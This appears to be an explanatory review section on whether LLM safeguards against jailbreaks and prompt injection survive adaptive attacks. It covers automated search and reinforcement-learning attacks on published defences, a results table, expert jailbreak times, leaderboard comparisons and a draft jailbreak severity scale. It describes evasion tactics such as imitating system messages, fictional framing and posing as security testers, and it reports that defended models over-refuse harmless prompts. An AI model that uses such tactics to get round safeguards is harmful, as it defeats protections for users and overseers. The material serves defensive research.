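A study could test this judgement by running all these attacks on a large set of models, as Angell and colleagues did with their 33 strategies. If models vulnerable to fake settings files also tend to be vulnerable to fake system messages in prose, but not especially to personas, the two families are real. If vulnerability to fake settings files instead correlates most closely with vulnerability to personas, the combination deserves its own category.

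## Whether defences hold when attackers adapt

Most of the success rates so far come from attacks written before the test began. A real attacker can read a refusal, change the prompt and try again. An "adaptive attack" is one revised in response to the defence it faces.

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks tends to overstate its safety because the set usually consists of prompts that worked on older models. Developers may have trained on those prompts or on close copies, and none targets the defence being tested. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

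### From one attempt to many

A fixed test also tends to give each attack only one try or a few. Suppose each attempt to extract a secret PIN has a probability *p* of working, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 99.3% after 500. A developer could correctly report that its model resists 99% of attacks, even though anyone who tried 500 times would almost certainly get the PIN.

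Real attempts are not independent, partly because failures cluster. Suppose ten chatbots each guard a PIN, and one leaks it on 10% of attempts while the other nine never do. The average leak rate is again 1%. After 100 attempts on each, an attacker would almost certainly have one PIN out of ten, a success rate of 10% instead of the 63% expected if every chatbot leaked independently on 1% of attempts, and another 400 attempts would add nothing.

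Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who sees how an attempt failed can improve the next one. Nasr and colleagues ran an automated search against an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defence. The search succeeded in every scenario, taking a median of 13 queries to reach the first success. Across all the models and defences, most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 of the 800 queries allowed, which suggests clustering matters too.

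Providers can also make repeated attempts harder. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that its model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts OpenAI considers higher risk. If a provider closed an account after ten failed attempts, an attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt would have only a 9.6% chance per account. But an attacker could open more accounts, or practise on an open-weight model similar to the target.

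A graph of success against attempts would show the effects of clustering and learning better than any single figure.

### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. For most of these, the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. Each automated attack repeatedly proposed a prompt, tested it, scored the result and used the score to write a better prompt.

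In the search attack, a language model rewrote earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. Another attack used reinforcement learning to update an attacking model as it ran 32 sessions of five attempts on each task. A third method, used on only one defence, relied on the target model's internal calculations. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

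These attackers had unusual advantages. The reinforcement-learning attacker received the methods section of each defence's paper, and the search had access to each filter's confidence score for whether a text was an attack. Security researchers normally assume that attackers know how a defence works, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret is out. The results show that someone can break these defences, but not how hard that would be for an ordinary customer.

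Three of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds a computer-optimised prompt meant to prevent jailbreaks. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against RPO 98% of the time.

Three other defences train the model on examples of attacks. StruQ, which trains models to keep instructions and data apart, failed in every case the team tested. MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate on a fixed test, but the search attack reached 96%. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed on all the HarmBench requests.

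Four more defences are filters that screen text for attacks, and the last two rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. One of these, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a different request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs, since these probably came from an injected instruction. Against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time when given no information about the check and 95% of the time when given full information. The other, Data Sentinel, failed in every trial.

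The table covers the defences that the team tested with two commercial models on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents. The fixed attack is a standard template supplied with AgentDojo. Each figure is the share of 80 scenarios (fewer for Protect AI) in which the agent carried out the attacker's task.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
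|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini with no added defence is the clearest example of a fixed test missing a weakness. The standard attack never worked on it, but the search attack worked in three-quarters of the scenarios. A developer who ran only the standard attack would have had no reason to add any protection.

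The table also shows slightly more benefit from the prompting defences than Nasr and colleagues describe. They write that these defences offer no improvement over an undefended model. That is about right for Gemini, but Spotlighting cut the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. With about 80 scenarios, a difference this large is probably not due to chance, although each search ran only once and results vary a lot between runs. The team expects a larger budget to raise the success rate on GPT-5 Mini too.

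People did even better than the search. In 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in every scenario. This comparison favours the people because it counts a success by any participant. Among participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

Most individual submissions failed, however. Against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, only 0.2–0.3% worked. If attempts were independent, a 0.2% chance of success on each would give an 86% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts, so reporting only the rate per attempt could make the defence look stronger than it is. For several other models, submissions succeeded more often with a defence than without it. This probably reflects who attempted which challenge and how hard they tried, since the defence is unlikely to have helped the attackers.

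### What the defended models had learned

Training a model against example attacks can teach it to recognise those examples rather than attacks in general. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested for this by giving defended models only harmless prompts. They studied two training defences, StruQ and SecAlign, on Llama 3 and Mistral models, along with five separate filters.

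In one experiment, each prompt contained two unrelated exam questions. The original Llama model refused the first question 0.5% of the time and the second 4% of the time. After StruQ training, the rates were 6% and 90%. The rates for Mistral with SecAlign were similar, at 1.1% and 89.6%. When prompts contained five questions, Mistral with StruQ refused each question more often than the one before it. Injected instructions often come late in the training examples, so the models had apparently learned to treat late text as suspicious.

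Li and colleagues also tested harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks, such as "override". The filter LakeraGuard wrongly flagged 58.5% of these prompts, compared with 9.1% of ordinary safe prompts. It still flagged 47.7% after the team removed the words, so most of the difference must come from something else about those prompts. The evidence that the words themselves cause false alarms is stronger for Protect AI, where removing them lowered the rate from 53.9% to 23.8%. The trained models were less sensitive to such words than these two filters, with false alarms rising by at most 16 percentage points.

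These experiments measured false refusals and included no attacks. Still, an adaptive attacker has an obvious way round a defence that relies on position and vocabulary, and the attacks that Nasr and colleagues found fit this explanation. Many of the attacks that got past filters did not look harmful or openly contradict the user. Against the trained defences, most of the reinforcement-learning attacker's attempts imitated system messages.

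The failure of StruQ and similar defences doesn't show that all training fails. Nasr and colleagues note that image classifiers became meaningfully robust only when developers searched for new attacks during training, rather than using a fixed set. Training with IH-Challenge also involves searching for new attacks. Human attackers beat the resulting model on only about 12% of tasks, a much better result than for any of the three trained defences.

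### How long an expert needs

If a determined expert can always jailbreak a model eventually, the time this takes is a better measure of its defences than the success rate, which stays at 100% however much they improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests on the first model, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new method. The institute expects a novice to take far longer.

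The institute has nevertheless found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. It also reports uneven progress. Biological misuse is among the best-defended areas, and the same model can be much easier to jailbreak for other harms. In data from a public contest, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. The institute attributes strong safeguards mostly to the effort developers put into them, so more capable models won't necessarily be safer.

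Defences for open-weight models have improved less. Anyone who runs one can switch off the surrounding filters and cheaply remove its trained refusals, and the developer can't fix copies that have already been downloaded.

### Developers' tests and outside tests

OpenAI's own results suggest that training has continued to improve. On its set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an almost fivefold reduction in the share not refused. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI says the model is also significantly more robust to jailbreaks over longer tasks, citing internal and external testing.

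However, OpenAI chose the requests and the attacks, and knew about them before it released the model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues more generally that developers usually compare a model with its predecessor, which shows whether it has improved but not whether it is secure by a common standard.

Outside tests of OpenAI's models were less reassuring. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the UK institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn tasks where the model acted as an agent. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but the institute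 expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

FAR.AI, however, found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in the 1,500 attacks on its leaderboard. Both results can be right, because FAR.AI used known techniques without adapting them, while the institute's experts could work on the model for hours. FAR.AI also tested the model after OpenAI had fixed the attacks the institute reported. The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) calls the standard behind the test "a floor, not a ceiling" and says that meeting it does not make a model secure. A null result on this test shows resistance to low-effort attacks with known techniques, which is useful but much weaker than resistance to experts.

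Models differ just as widely in how well they resist instructions hidden in web pages and files. In Gray Swan's tests, these attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, compared with 2.3% against Gemini 4 Argon and only slightly more against Anthropic's models. iAfrica reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse also weakened under sustained pressure in the tests.

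Outside testers aren't always completely independent. Gray Swan also runs private evaluations for AI developers, and it created 12 of its 17 public benchmarks with Nvidia. It says it funds the public tests itself, controls the findings and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. Nvidia's poor result on hidden instructions is some evidence that the partnership did not win it a favourable score.

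### What a successful jailbreak is worth

Seven hours of expert work would put off a curious amateur but not a state intelligence service. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that relied on the operators posing as legitimate security testers to its model, Claude.

The operators made a claim about their own identity, which is different from faking a system message. Their text arrived under the user tag and did come from a user, so a model could have identified the text's role correctly and still helped. An honest security tester might send the same message, and nothing in the conversation can reliably distinguish that tester from the operators. A provider would need other evidence, such as verified identity or the account's past behaviour. Software can also restrict which computers an agent may connect to, whatever its user claims to be.

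A jailbreak can also attract far more attention than it deserves. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that Amazon got past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 in 2026 by describing a security exercise differently. The US government restricted exports of the model, which was unavailable for three weeks. But weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws in the code. Techzine agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was minor at most, though it acknowledged knowing few of the details.

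Anthropic then published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware calls it strikingly similar to the Frontier Model Forum's framework from November 2026, which gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3.

| Score | What a 0 means | What a 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | Close to the model's abilities without safeguards |
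| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyber operation |
| Ease of deployment | Needs constant guidance from a skilled person | A novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs a lot of money, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. Together they produce a rating from low to critical. The Fable jailbreak would probably score 0 for capability gain, because other models could do the same work. The jailbreaks that the UK institute found in GPT-5.6 might score much higher, since they appeared to preserve the model's performance on offensive hacking tests.

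The comparison with existing tools changes as technology improves. A jailbreak that scores 3 for capability gain in 2026 might score 0 in 2028 if every freely available model can do the same thing by then. This is a sensible measure of the extra harm that one jailbreak causes, but it has the awkward consequence that a poorly protected model lowers the rating of jailbreaks in all the others, because an attacker could use that model instead. FAR.AI also points out that attackers can move between models, and gives this as a reason for every developer to meet a minimum standard.

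The framework is also a first version, open for comment until 21 December 2026, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then. A common scale might still help when researchers report jailbreaks to developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that developers listen to these reports but dispute the severity of the jailbreaks, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers. Developers are members of the Forum, so outside researchers may want a say in how it assigns the scores.

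### How the four views fare

The adaptive attacks give some support to the view that models infer a text's authority from its style. The reinforcement-learning attacker was rewarded only for success, yet against the trained defences it mostly ended up imitating system messages. This would have been a poor strategy if the models reliably used tags to identify the source of a text. But nobody measured the models' internal role signals during these attacks, so the models may have classified the text as untrusted and followed it anyway. Some other successful attacks presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's own, which can work even if the model correctly identifies the source of the text.

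Gaps in safety training would explain the results at least as well. A model that has learned to associate attacks with certain words and with text late in the prompt will miss an attack that avoids both, whether the attack uses a persona, a data format or neither. One of the successful attacks on RPO that Nasr and colleagues published relied on fiction. Their search also tried many formats, including JSON and YAML, but they don't report a success rate for each, so their results can't show whether role-play or JSON is unusually good at defeating defences.

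The evidence that instruction priority can be trained is mixed. Training on fixed examples failed badly, but GPT-5 Mini resisted the search better than the other models, and OpenAI's later models refuse more of its jailbreaks. These gains make attacks harder but still possible. They also can't all be credited to training, because the UK institute says the improvement it measured also followed the addition of real-time monitoring, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

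The case for putting protection outside the model is strongest where an ordinary program enforces the limit. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs because these would have ruled out their attack in most of the scenarios, though they too note that such designs make the system less useful. The filters they tested were also outside the model, but they were themselves language models, and the search got past all of them. For an agent that can send money, this favours fixed limits on its actions over another model that tries to spot attacks. Such limits don't help when a chatbot playing a villain writes something harmful. There the developer still has to rely on training and classifiers, and on making each new jailbreak slow to find.
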